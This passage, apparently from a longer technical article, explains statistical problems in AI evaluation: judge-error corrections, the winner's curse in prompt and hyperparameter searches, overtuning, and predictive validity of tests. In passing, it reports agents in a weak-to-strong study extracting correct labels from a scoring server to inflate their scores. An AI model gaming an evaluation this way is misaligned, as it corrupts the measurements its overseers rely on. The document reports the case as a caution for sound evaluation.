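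*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these corrections on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes. In each of 1,000 random splits, the researchers treated 10% of the votes as known and hid the rest. They aimed for intervals that contain the true rate 90% of the time.

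| Method | How often the interval contained the true rate | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge | from 0% to nearly 100% | not compared |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |

PPI++ gave the most useful intervals of the three corrections. But with 45 human labels alone, roughly the number available in each test, the usual formula for a proportion gives an interval about 25 points wide. The judges were weak, since their sensitivity was only 14 to 46 points above their false positive rate, and probably added little or nothing to the labels. The experiment is good evidence that the correction removes bias, but not that a judge saved any human work on this task.

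The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled and unlabelled samples, but the failure rates may differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the judge's average error to be the same in both, which is usually false if the evaluator has put extra failures into the labelled sample. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, and that 50% of the labelled outputs and 20% of the unlabelled outputs are failures. The judge flags 60% of the labelled outputs, ten points too many, and 42% of the unlabelled ones. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the ten points and estimates a failure rate of 32% for the unlabelled outputs, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 20%.

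For most evaluations, the assumption behind prediction-powered inference is easier to satisfy than stable error rates, because the evaluator can choose the labelled sample at random from the outputs being evaluated. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when an evaluator uses one set of estimated error rates for two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a difference between sensitivity and false positive rate of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

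The judge's uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Using separate error rates for each model avoided that false confidence but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends estimating $s-f$ for each model before trusting any correction, and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

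When failures are rare, labeling random outputs is an inefficient use of people's time, because nearly all of the outputs are harmless. In the opening example, people could instead read all 2,088 flagged outputs, which would identify the 90 real failures among them, and then read a random 3,000 of the 97,912 outputs that the judge cleared. Since the judge missed only ten failures, this sample would most likely contain none. In that case, by the rule of three, at most about 0.1% of the cleared outputs, or 98, would be failures, so the total would be between 90 and about 188. This method takes 5,088 readings and does not require an estimate of the judge's error rates.

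## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, a candidate's score depends partly on which test items it gets. Luck raises some scores and lowers others, so a search that keeps the top scorer tends to keep a lucky candidate. The winner's score is therefore too high on average, even when each candidate's score is right on average. This bias is called the winner's curse, and Smith and Winkler (2006) described it in *The Optimizer's Curse* for any decision that ranks options by uncertain estimates.

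### Why the top score is too high

Suppose candidate $i$ has a true accuracy $\mu_i$ and a measured score $x_i=\mu_i+\varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $b$ the candidate that is truly best. Then $x_w\ge x_b$ and $\mu_w\le\mu_b$, and subtracting gives

$$\varepsilon_w=x_w-\mu_w\ \ge\ x_b-\mu_b=\varepsilon_b.$$

The test does not affect which candidate is truly best, so that candidate's error $\varepsilon_b$ averages zero. The winner's error $\varepsilon_w$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon_b$, so it averages at least zero, and more than zero if noise can change which candidate wins.

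The bias depends on the noise and the number of candidates. If $K$ candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation $e$, the top score is too high by $\kappa_K e$ on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one, so the highest estimate averages 0.85.

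If 16 instructions all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is scored on its own 100 questions, the standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/100}$, or 4.6 percentage points. The highest score is expected to be $\kappa_{16} = 1.77$ standard errors above the true accuracy, or about 78%, even though the instruction that earned it is no more accurate than the others.

### Shrinkage

Candidates usually differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true accuracies. The scores then vary with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and the share of their variance that comes from real differences is

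$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

If the true accuracies are also normal, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead over the average is $h^2$ times its measured lead. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

Suppose the true accuracies of the 16 instructions have a standard deviation of 2 points around a mean of 70%. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the winner appears to be about 8.8 points above average. But $h^2$, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true differences, is $4/25$, or 0.16, so the winner's true lead is only about 1.4 points. A developer who reports 78.8% should expect about 71.4% on new questions.

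| Candidates | Questions for each | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 8.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 12.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 16.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 16 | 1,000 | 4.4 points | 2.9 points |

Adding candidates still improves the choice here, but it inflates the reported score much faster. On average, testing 16 candidates on 1,000 questions each (16,000 answers) finds a better instruction than testing 1,000 candidates on 100 questions each (100,000 answers).

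The curse is milder when the real differences are larger. If the true spread were 10 points instead of 2, the winner's score would be too high by about 3.4 points instead of 7.4. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to that paper replaced some simulation results affected by a programming error, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

### Scoring every candidate on the same items

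Developers usually test all candidates on the same questions, so the scores share some of their noise. An unusually hard set of questions lowers every score together, and this shared error cannot change which candidate scores highest. Only questions that some candidates get right and others get wrong affect the ranking.

Suppose that for any two of the 16 instructions, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of questions. The error in each score then has a part shared by all 16, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, and a part specific to that instruction, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. If all 16 are truly 70% accurate, the top score is too high by about 3.9 points instead of 8.1. If their true accuracies have a spread of 2 points, the winner's true lead rises from 1.4 to 2.4 points for the same number of answers. The developer still does not know whether the questions were hard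 or easy, so any single score can be several points off in either direction.

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured the effect on real answers from one 7-billion-parameter model. They ran it in eight configurations, varying the prompting and the randomness of its replies. They treated each configuration's accuracy on 4,000 MMLU-Pro exam questions as its true accuracy, then simulated small tests by drawing questions at random. The top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by an average of 3.09 points when all eight configurations shared 64 questions, and by 18.87 points when each had its own eight questions.

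Sharing questions also improved the choice of configuration. The selected configuration was 0.44 points worse than the best available with shared questions and 2.54 points worse with separate ones. Both methods used the same total number of questions, but sharing took more computation, with 512 answers instead of 64. Much of its advantage therefore comes from testing each configuration on more questions. The result matters most when questions are expensive to write or label.

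The normal approximation can be poor when tests are very short. For three groups of classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, it predicted that the top score on eight items each would be 7.6 to 7.9 points too high. The actual figure was 2.1 to 2.4 points, because a score cannot exceed 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the bias for independent errors of any shape,

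$$\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{2K}}\,\sqrt{V},$$

where $V$ is the sum of the candidates' error variances. For the 16 instructions with separate questions, the limit is 12.5 points, compared with 8.1 under the normal approximation. A developer can calculate it without running any more tests, but it is a ceiling, not an estimate.

### Loops that reuse a small selection set

A search that revises its incumbent makes this choice many times, often with the same test items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions. The program scores these on the selection set and adopts the best one if it scores higher than the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. Each run lasts 20 rounds, all using the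 same selection set.

The main models were the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The tasks were to classify questions by the type of answer expected (TREC), sort messages from bank customers into 77 categories (Banking77), and solve school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured true performance on 600 held-out questions per task.

In some initial loops, every proposed instruction was scored on the held-out questions, but those scores did not influence the search. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

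The winner's curse is worse when most proposals are harmful, because the loop accepts a harmful change only when noise makes it look like an improvement. If a rewrite is truly 4 points worse than the incumbent and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 4 points, the loop accepts it 16% of the time. When accepted, it appears 2.1 points better on average, an overestimate of 6.1 points.

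Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses for the main experiment before the first run. They took the examples of wrong answers from a separate set of questions, so that the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives averages over eight runs with greedy acceptance. Inflation is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items |
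|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 points | 1.4 points | 13.7 points | 24.2 points |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 points | 1.3 points | 14.0 points | 20.4 points |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 points | 2.7 points | −0.6 points | −0.5 points |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 items in the selection set and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it fell just short of significance. Larger selection sets also led to better instructions on TREC, but the difference on GSM8K could easily have been chance. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection-set score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

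The selection model explains the first step of these loops fairly well. Hu and Tang estimated the average effect and spread of proposals from separate pilot runs, and calculated how much an accepted change should overstate its gain. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, the calculated overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. These figures are close even though the calculation was too high in some cases and too low in others. On Banking77, for example, it gave 7.0 points and the observed figure was 12.9, although that figure comes from only four accepted changes.

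In later rounds, accepted changes overstated their gains by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model implies. A likely reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in: an incumbent chosen partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and every later candidate has to beat it. Suppose an incumbent that is truly 70% accurate got 14 of 16 questions right. A candidate that is truly 80% accurate needs at least 15 to beat it, and has only a 14% chance of getting them if its answers are unrelated to the incumbent's. The inflated score blocks harmful changes, but it can also block good ones. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect. Drawing new selection questions every round did not raise the final gain, but they tried this in only one setting, with three runs.

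A better starting point leaves less room for real improvement, so luck accounts for more of the reported gain. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, started from an already competent instruction. In four loops per task with 16 items, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but the held-out changes were −2.2 and 0.0 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

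### Inflated scores in GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also measured the scores that the prompt optimizers GEPA and MIPROv2 use to pick the instruction they return. Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions. These are the average gains over the starting program when GEPA had 16 selection items and a budget of 1,000 scored answers:

| Task | Gain on the selection set | Gain on held-out questions |
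|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 selection items, the two measures of gain differed by at most 3 points. But after 2,250 scored answers, GEPA's real gain on TREC was about the same with 16 items (18.5 points) as with 256 (19.0 points). The smaller set let GEPA build a pool of 91 programs, compared with 9 for the larger set, and this wider search apparently made up for the noisier selection.

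MIPROv2 works from a fixed pool of instructions, so a smaller selection set did not let it try more of them. On TREC, it gained 11.4 held-out points with a 256-item selection set and 5.8 with a 16-item set, though the larger set required 16 times as many scored answers. On Banking77 with 16 items, the selection scores implied a gain of 5 points, but the returned programs were 1.6 points worse than the starting one.

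These figures show that a developer who runs a tool like GEPA on a small selection set should not quote the score it prints. They are not evidence that GEPA's published gains are inflated, because its developers reported accuracy on separate test questions.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If greedy acceptance lets in lucky candidates, an obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. Hu and Tang compared it with three stricter rules:

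- McNemar's test looks only at questions that the candidate and the incumbent answer differently, one rightly and one wrongly. The loop accepts the candidate if its advantage would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.
- Select-then-confirm chooses the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate shrinks each measured gain, using the average effect and spread of proposals in pilot runs, and accepts the best candidate only if its estimated true gain is positive.

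With independent noise, the Bayes gate reduces to a minimum measured gain of

$$\tau=-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposal, $s$ is the spread of those effects and $e$ is the noise in a comparison. If the average proposal lowers accuracy by 4 points, the spread is 5 points and the noise 6 points, a candidate must appear at least 5.8 points better. Greedy acceptance, which requires only a gain above zero, is the best rule for a single decision only when the average proposal neither helps nor harms.

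Calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh questions, but none of the rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points below, a difference that could be due to chance. On TREC, McNemar's test did 7.4 points worse with the small model and 12.3 points worse with the large one.

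With 16 questions, McNemar's test requires at least five wins and no losses. In eight runs of the 1.5B model on TREC, the test accepted two changes in total, while greedy acceptance accepted 22, of which only four lowered held-out accuracy. Rejecting so many real improvements did more harm than the few mistakes it prevented would have done. The Bayes gate did worst on GSM8K, where its estimates came from a single pilot run. Lock-in may also have made greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. The results cover only instruction-writing with small models, so a stricter rule might still be better where a bad change does lasting damage.

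### Overtuning

An inflated score does no harm to the choice if the candidates stay in the right order. The damage comes when a lucky candidate replaces a better one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens in searches over training configurations. If $\lambda_t^*$ is the incumbent after $t$ trials, then

$$\text{overtuning}_t=\text{test}(\lambda_t^*)-\min_{t'\le t}\text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*),$$

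where $\text{test}$ is the true error on new data. It is the amount by which the current incumbent is worse than the best incumbent so far. To compare different problems, Schneider and colleagues divide it by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration.

Suppose a search has three incumbents in turn:

| Incumbent | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
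| First | 20% | 21% |
| Second | 17% | 18% |
| Third | 16% | 19% |

The last replacement lowered the validation error but raised the test error by 1 point. The second incumbent had improved on the first by 3 points of test error, so the relative overtuning is one third. If the third incumbent's test error were 22%, the relative overtuning would be 4/3, and the developer would have done better to keep the first configuration. Schneider and colleagues call values above 1 severe.

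In a reanalysis of seven published collections of searches, most of them with small models on tabular data, about 60% of runs had no overtuning. In 70% of runs, the loss was less than a tenth of the possible improvement. About 10% had severe overtuning.

These percentages leave out about 38.5% of all runs. Schneider and colleagues excluded runs with a test improvement below 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the division gives huge or undefined values when no incumbent improves much on the first configuration. The severe cases therefore make up about 6% of all runs, and some of the excluded runs may also have ended with a worse configuration than they started with. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and severe cases in more than 15%.

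Noise in the test scores could slightly exaggerate the problem. The formula compares the final incumbent's test error with the lowest test error among all the incumbents, and that minimum is likely to be too low by chance.

To find out what makes overtuning more likely, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches from one collection, each with 500 configurations. The searches differed in learning algorithm, performance measure, data set size and error estimation method. Going from 500 to 5,000 observations roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Replacing a single split into training and validation data with five repeats of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds by 38%. In five-fold cross-validation, each fifth of the data serves once as the validation set, so the score depends less on any one split. Longer searches had more overtuning, but the effect levelled off.

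They also compared random search with two Bayesian optimizers, SMAC and HEBO, over 250 configurations. The odds of some overtuning were 21% higher with SMAC and 9% higher with HEBO than with random search, but when overtuning occurred, it was about a quarter smaller. A surrogate may smooth out some of the noise and steer the search towards regions where many configurations do well, instead of towards one lucky result.

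### When reusing a test set does little harm

Machine-learning researchers have used the same public test sets for years, apparently with less overfitting than these results might suggest. Schneider and colleagues report that Roelofs and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in competitions on Kaggle, where entrants can repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public test set. Viakhirev and colleagues cite a similar result by Recht and colleagues (2019), who collected new test images for two standard image-recognition benchmarks. Models scored lower on the new images, but overfitting to the old ones did not explain the drop.

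Both results are consistent with the winner's curse, which is small when the test set is large and the candidates tend to be right on the same items. If 1,000 models were all 90% accurate and each answered a separate set of 10,000 questions, the best would score only about 1 point too high. If they all answered the same questions and any two differed in correctness on 4% of them, the bias would fall to about half a point. Real differences of several points between models would also keep most of them in the right order. By contrast, Hu and Tang's loops used only 16 questions, and their proposals rarely improved on the incumbent.

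A small bias can still matter at the top of a ranking, where scores are close together. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a correction called RULER to leaderboards and estimates that one winning score was 0.9 points too high, which lowers it to 78.3%. A model that scored half a point below the winner's original score might be just as good.

These calculations treat each candidate as independent of earlier scores, but a search can also use those scores to work out the correct answers. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents recovered correct labels by changing one prediction at a time. A larger test set would have slowed this but not prevented it. For ordinary searches, the evidence is mixed on whether the gap between validation and test scores grows with the number of trials. Schneider and colleagues cite a study of 17 data sets that found no significant growth and another of 64 data sets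 that found growth under Bayesian optimization.

### Correcting the report or the choice

Correcting the winner's score helps the developer predict how it will perform, but another candidate may still be better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, similarly distinguishes error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. It argues that the term "winner's curse" alone does not define what an experimenter wants to reduce.

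| Remedy | Effect on the reported score | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| More selection items or repeated cross-validation | Less inflated | Usually better |
| Fresh items for the chosen candidate | Unbiased | None |
| Equal shrinkage of all scores | Less biased | None |
| Choosing by posterior mean | Less biased | Better when some scores are more reliable than others |
| A new data split for each configuration | Can be more inflated | Better in some settings |
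| Selection-aware estimates and intervals | Corrected, with a margin of error | Little or none |

The simplest way to correct the winner's reported score is to score it again on fresh held-out items. This works however many candidates the developer has tried, which helps because developers often lose count. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) points out that trying different ways of preparing the data by hand is also tuning, although people often don't recognize or report it. A correction based on the number of candidates would be too small if it left out these trials.

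Hu and Tang tested whether a small set of fresh items could correct overstated gains. After 19 rounds with 16 selection items, the loops' own scores overstated the total gain by 10.8 points on average, and the typical error of a single estimate was 15.5 points. Scoring only the starting instruction and the incumbent on 64 new questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points. This required 128 extra answers, a tenth of the loop's nominal budget. Shrinkage based on the loop's own records needed no extra answers and removed most of the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks.

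Shrinkage can change which instruction ranks first when some scores are less reliable than others, because it pulls those scores more strongly towards the average. If it pulls every score towards the same average by the same factor, the order stays the same. Suppose instruction A scores 80% on 100 questions and B scores 78% on 1,000, and the true accuracies of similar instructions average 70% with a spread of 4 points. The estimated true accuracies are then 74.3% for A and 77.1% for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

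In Bayesian optimization, the surrogate's predicted mean (the posterior mean) makes this adjustment, lowering an isolated high score more when similar configurations did badly. Schneider and colleagues cite a study by Lévesque (2018) that tuned support vector machines on 118 data sets and found that selecting by posterior mean could improve performance on new data. Reserving separate data for the final selection made performance worse because it left less data for the search.

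Lévesque's study also found a benefit from reshuffling, which means drawing a new split into training and validation data for each configuration. Schneider and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the setting. Across all their random searches, reshuffling slightly increased overtuning. But with a single validation split and AUROC as the measure, it reduced the odds of overtuning by 23% and brought the chosen configuration closer to the best one tried. It also widened the gap between that configuration's validation and test scores by 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, which made the reported score less trustworthy.

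If a fixed split happens to favour one region of the search space, it favours that region in every trial. Using a new split for each trial makes it less likely that one region is favoured throughout the search. However, it also makes comparisons between individual configurations noisier, because they are no longer scored on the same items.

Other methods try to give the winner a margin of error that accounts for the fact that the data were used to choose it. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate such intervals and add some randomness to the selection. They report shorter intervals than existing methods give, while choosing nearly as well as a rule that takes the top scorers.

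*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIREN, a method for prompt searches. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and scores them on separate questions. SIREN splits these questions into random halves ten times. Each time, it uses one half to set a weight for every candidate and the other half to measure their weighted average accuracy. The final estimate is the mean over the splits, and a resampling procedure gives its margin of error.

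Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points, while the highest score on the shortlist was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Much of that difference may come from the choice of reference, which was the accuracy of SIREN's own weighted choice, rather than from the winner's curse. Under the settings they used, candidates with scores of 60% and 70% get weights of about 48% and 52%, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average accuracy. A developer who plans to deploy the best candidate needs that candidate's accuracy instead, as Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledge.

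Another comparison in the same experiment gives a better idea of the inflation. One method picked the single best candidate on half of the questions, scored it on the other half and averaged the results over ten splits. Its estimates were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the highest score on the full set. Even this difference may include a small loss from choosing the candidate with half as many questions.

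Whatever selection method the developer uses, checking a small improvement takes many fresh questions. If the old and new instructions differ in correctness on 20% of questions, the standard error of the measured gain is 5.6 percentage points with 64 questions and 2 points with 500. With a 64-question audit, the developer can therefore detect that an apparent 20-point gain is false but cannot confirm a real 3-point gain.

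## When the test or surrogate tracks the wrong thing

Retesting a winner on fresh questions removes the luck from its score, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. If an evaluator wants helpful answers and the judge gives long ones higher scores, the same long-winded candidate will win whether there are 64 new questions or 64,000.

### Reliability and predictive validity

A test is reliable if repeating it gives consistent scores. Its predictive validity is the correlation, across candidates, between its score and the outcome that matters. Averaging repeated runs raises that correlation by reducing noise, but only up to the correlation a noise-free version of the test would have.

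Let $V$ be this ceiling and $r$ the reliability, meaning the correlation between two independent runs of the test on the same candidates. The average of $k$ runs then correlates with the outcome at

$$V\sqrt{\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}}.$$

If $V$ and $r$ are both 0.5, the correlation with the outcome is 0.35 for one run, 0.45 for four and 0.48 for ten, and adding more runs can't raise it above 0.5.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, simulated many tests of this kind. Each score was the sum of a part that reflects the outcome, a part peculiar to the test, and noise. The peculiar part is the same in every run, so it makes a test more reliable and less valid. Two invented tests show the effect, with the size of each part given as a standard deviation:

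| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Part that reflects the outcome | 1 | 1 |
| Part peculiar to the test | 2 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 1 | 1 |
| Reliability | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Correlation with the outcome, one run | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Correlation with the outcome, many runs | 0.45 | 0.89 |

A developer who chose the more repeatable test would pick A, which is a much worse guide. In the simulation, more reliable tests still tended to be more valid, because a strong outcome part improves both reliability and validity. Reliability is therefore weak evidence of validity, but people have usually measured only reliability.

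### A model of drug discovery

Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research had become so expensive. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, even as chemists became able to make and test vastly more compounds.

In their model, each candidate has a test score $Y$ and a true value $R$. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. A candidate passes if $Y$ reaches a threshold $y_t$, and it is good if $R$ reaches a threshold $r_t$. The share of passing candidates that are good, the positive predictive value, is

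$$\frac{P(Y\ge y_t\ \text{and}\ R\ge r_t)}{P(Y\ge y_t)}.$$

Throughput enters through the threshold. A laboratory that can test 1,000 compounds for each one it takes forward can set $y_t$ so high that only the top 1 in 1,000 pass. These are the model's results when 1% of all candidates are good:

| Candidates that pass | Good ones among them, correlation 0.5 | Good ones among them, correlation 0.6 |
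|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% | 35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 34% | 52% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 46% | 67% |

Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than raising throughput tenfold. The table shows that the advantage depends on the starting point. A laboratory whose test has a correlation of 0.5 and passes 1 compound in 100 gains more from screening ten times as many compounds (23%) than from raising the correlation to 0.6 (19%). If it passes 1 in 1,000, the two improvements help about equally, and if it passes a smaller fraction, raising the correlation helps more.

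In the same model, the candidate with the highest of $N$ scores has an expected true value of $\rho\,\kappa_N$, where $\kappa_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws. With a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 to 10,000 candidates raises this value from 1.25 to 1.93 standard deviations above average. A test with a correlation of 0.8 reaches 2.01 with only 100 candidates. The weaker test would need nearly 20,000 candidates to match it.

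Scannell and Bosley suggest that drug research slowed because the most valid laboratory tests had already produced good drugs, which left researchers with diseases for which only poor tests existed. Their model shows only that this effect could be large enough to explain the slowdown. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues give antibiotics as a historical example. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. These screens were more productive than those of the late 1990s and early 2000s, which tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets. Other things also changed between the two periods, so the comparison supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

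### When a second test helps

To see whether several mediocre tests can replace one good one, Scannell and Bosley modelled screens in which a candidate must pass each test in turn. One candidate in ten was good, each test's threshold was set at the top tenth of the starting set, and every test had the same correlation with the outcome and with every other test.

| Tests | Correlation | Candidates screened per good one found |
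|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 |

A perfect test would need ten. The single test at 0.9 lets through about 71% of the good candidates, the two tests at 0.7 together let through about 30%, and the three at 0.6 about 14%. Candidates that pass the single test are also more likely to be good than those that pass either combination.

A second test is most useful if it correlates well with the outcome and poorly with the first test. Suppose two tests each have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and a correlation of $r$ with each other. Their average then has a correlation with the outcome of

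$$0.5\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}.$$

This is 0.71 if the tests are uncorrelated, 0.58 if $r$ is 0.5, and only 0.51 if $r$ is 0.9, because the second test then mostly repeats the errors of the first. But few candidates do well on both tests when the tests are uncorrelated. If each test passes the top tenth, only 1 candidate in 100 passes both, so the laboratory has to start with more candidates.

Adding a test can make the selection worse. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, the second has 0.2, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The best prediction of the outcome from scores $x$ and $y$ is then $0.94x-0.56y$. Among candidates with the same score on the first test, those that score higher on the second tend to be worse, because their first score probably reflects more of what the tests share and less of the candidates' quality. A rule that requires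 a high score on both tests favours these candidates.

### Whether the model fits AI searches

Scannell and Bosley did not study AI, so applying their results to configurations and prompts is an inference, and it depends on several assumptions.

One condition is that good candidates are rare. Scannell and colleagues put the limit at about 10% of candidates. A search for one of the best few configurations, or for prompts that cause a rare failure, meets this condition. A developer who would be happy with any configuration in the top half has much less to gain from a better test.

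The model also assumes normal distributions. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other shapes and report results that were "sometimes identical, often similar, but sometimes predictably different". Large errors are the main danger for a search. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and one candidate in 1,000 also exploits a flaw in the test that adds ten standard deviations to its score, whatever its true quality. The correlation across all candidates hardly changes, falling from 0.50 to 0.48, but the winner's expected true value changes a great deal:

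| Candidates | Without the flaw | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.75 |

A search over 100 candidates usually includes none that exploits the flaw, but a search over 10,000 includes about ten, and one of them wins. Searching more candidates then makes the result worse, which cannot happen in the normal model. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, for example, agents that extracted correct labels from the scoring server got scores far above their quality. If the true values are heavy-tailed instead, so that a few candidates are far better than the rest, a larger search can be worth more than the normal model predicts.

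AI developers can measure how well a small-scale test predicts results at a larger size by training a random sample of configurations at the larger size, including some that did badly in the small test. Drug companies can rarely measure the predictive validity of their screening tests this way, because rejected compounds never reach patients. Measuring the correlation only among candidates that passed the test is misleading. If the correlation is 0.5 across all candidates, it is about 0.23 among the top tenth of scorers.

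The improvements that matter so much in the model are hard to confirm in practice, though, because measuring a correlation precisely takes many candidates. A developer needs about 160 candidates for each test to have an 80% chance of telling a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7, and about 760 to tell 0.5 from 0.6. With 25 candidates, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0.13 to 0.75.

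### Accurate surrogates with bad picks

The calculations so far treat candidates as random draws. A surrogate-guided search instead selects the candidates with the highest predictions, so the surrogate's accuracy on random candidates may not apply to them.

A mediocre surrogate can still be useful on candidates similar to its training data. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a model that predicts the efficiency of solar cells from their recipes. On held-out recipes, its predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.44 with measured efficiency, but the ten recipes it ranked highest averaged 23.7% efficiency, compared with 19.7% for recipes chosen at random. The paper notes that this does not establish how well the model ranks new recipes written by an optimizer.

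*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that average accuracy is not enough to tell whether a surrogate will pick a good candidate. Suppose 10,000 candidates have true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a surrogate predicts all of them exactly except the worst, which it rates just above the best. The surrogate explains 99.9% of the variation in true values, but its top pick has a value of 0. Conversely, a surrogate with very poor average accuracy may pick the best candidate. The paper also shows that if the errors average zero and large ones are as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the top prediction is too high by at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$ on average, where $N$ is the number of candidates. This limit grows slowly, from $4.3\sigma$ for 100 candidates to $6.1\sigma$ for 10,000. It does not cover errors that are systematically positive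 in one part of the set.

Such errors arise when the surrogate has the wrong shape, which statisticians call misspecification. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a simple case. One setting $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the true score is

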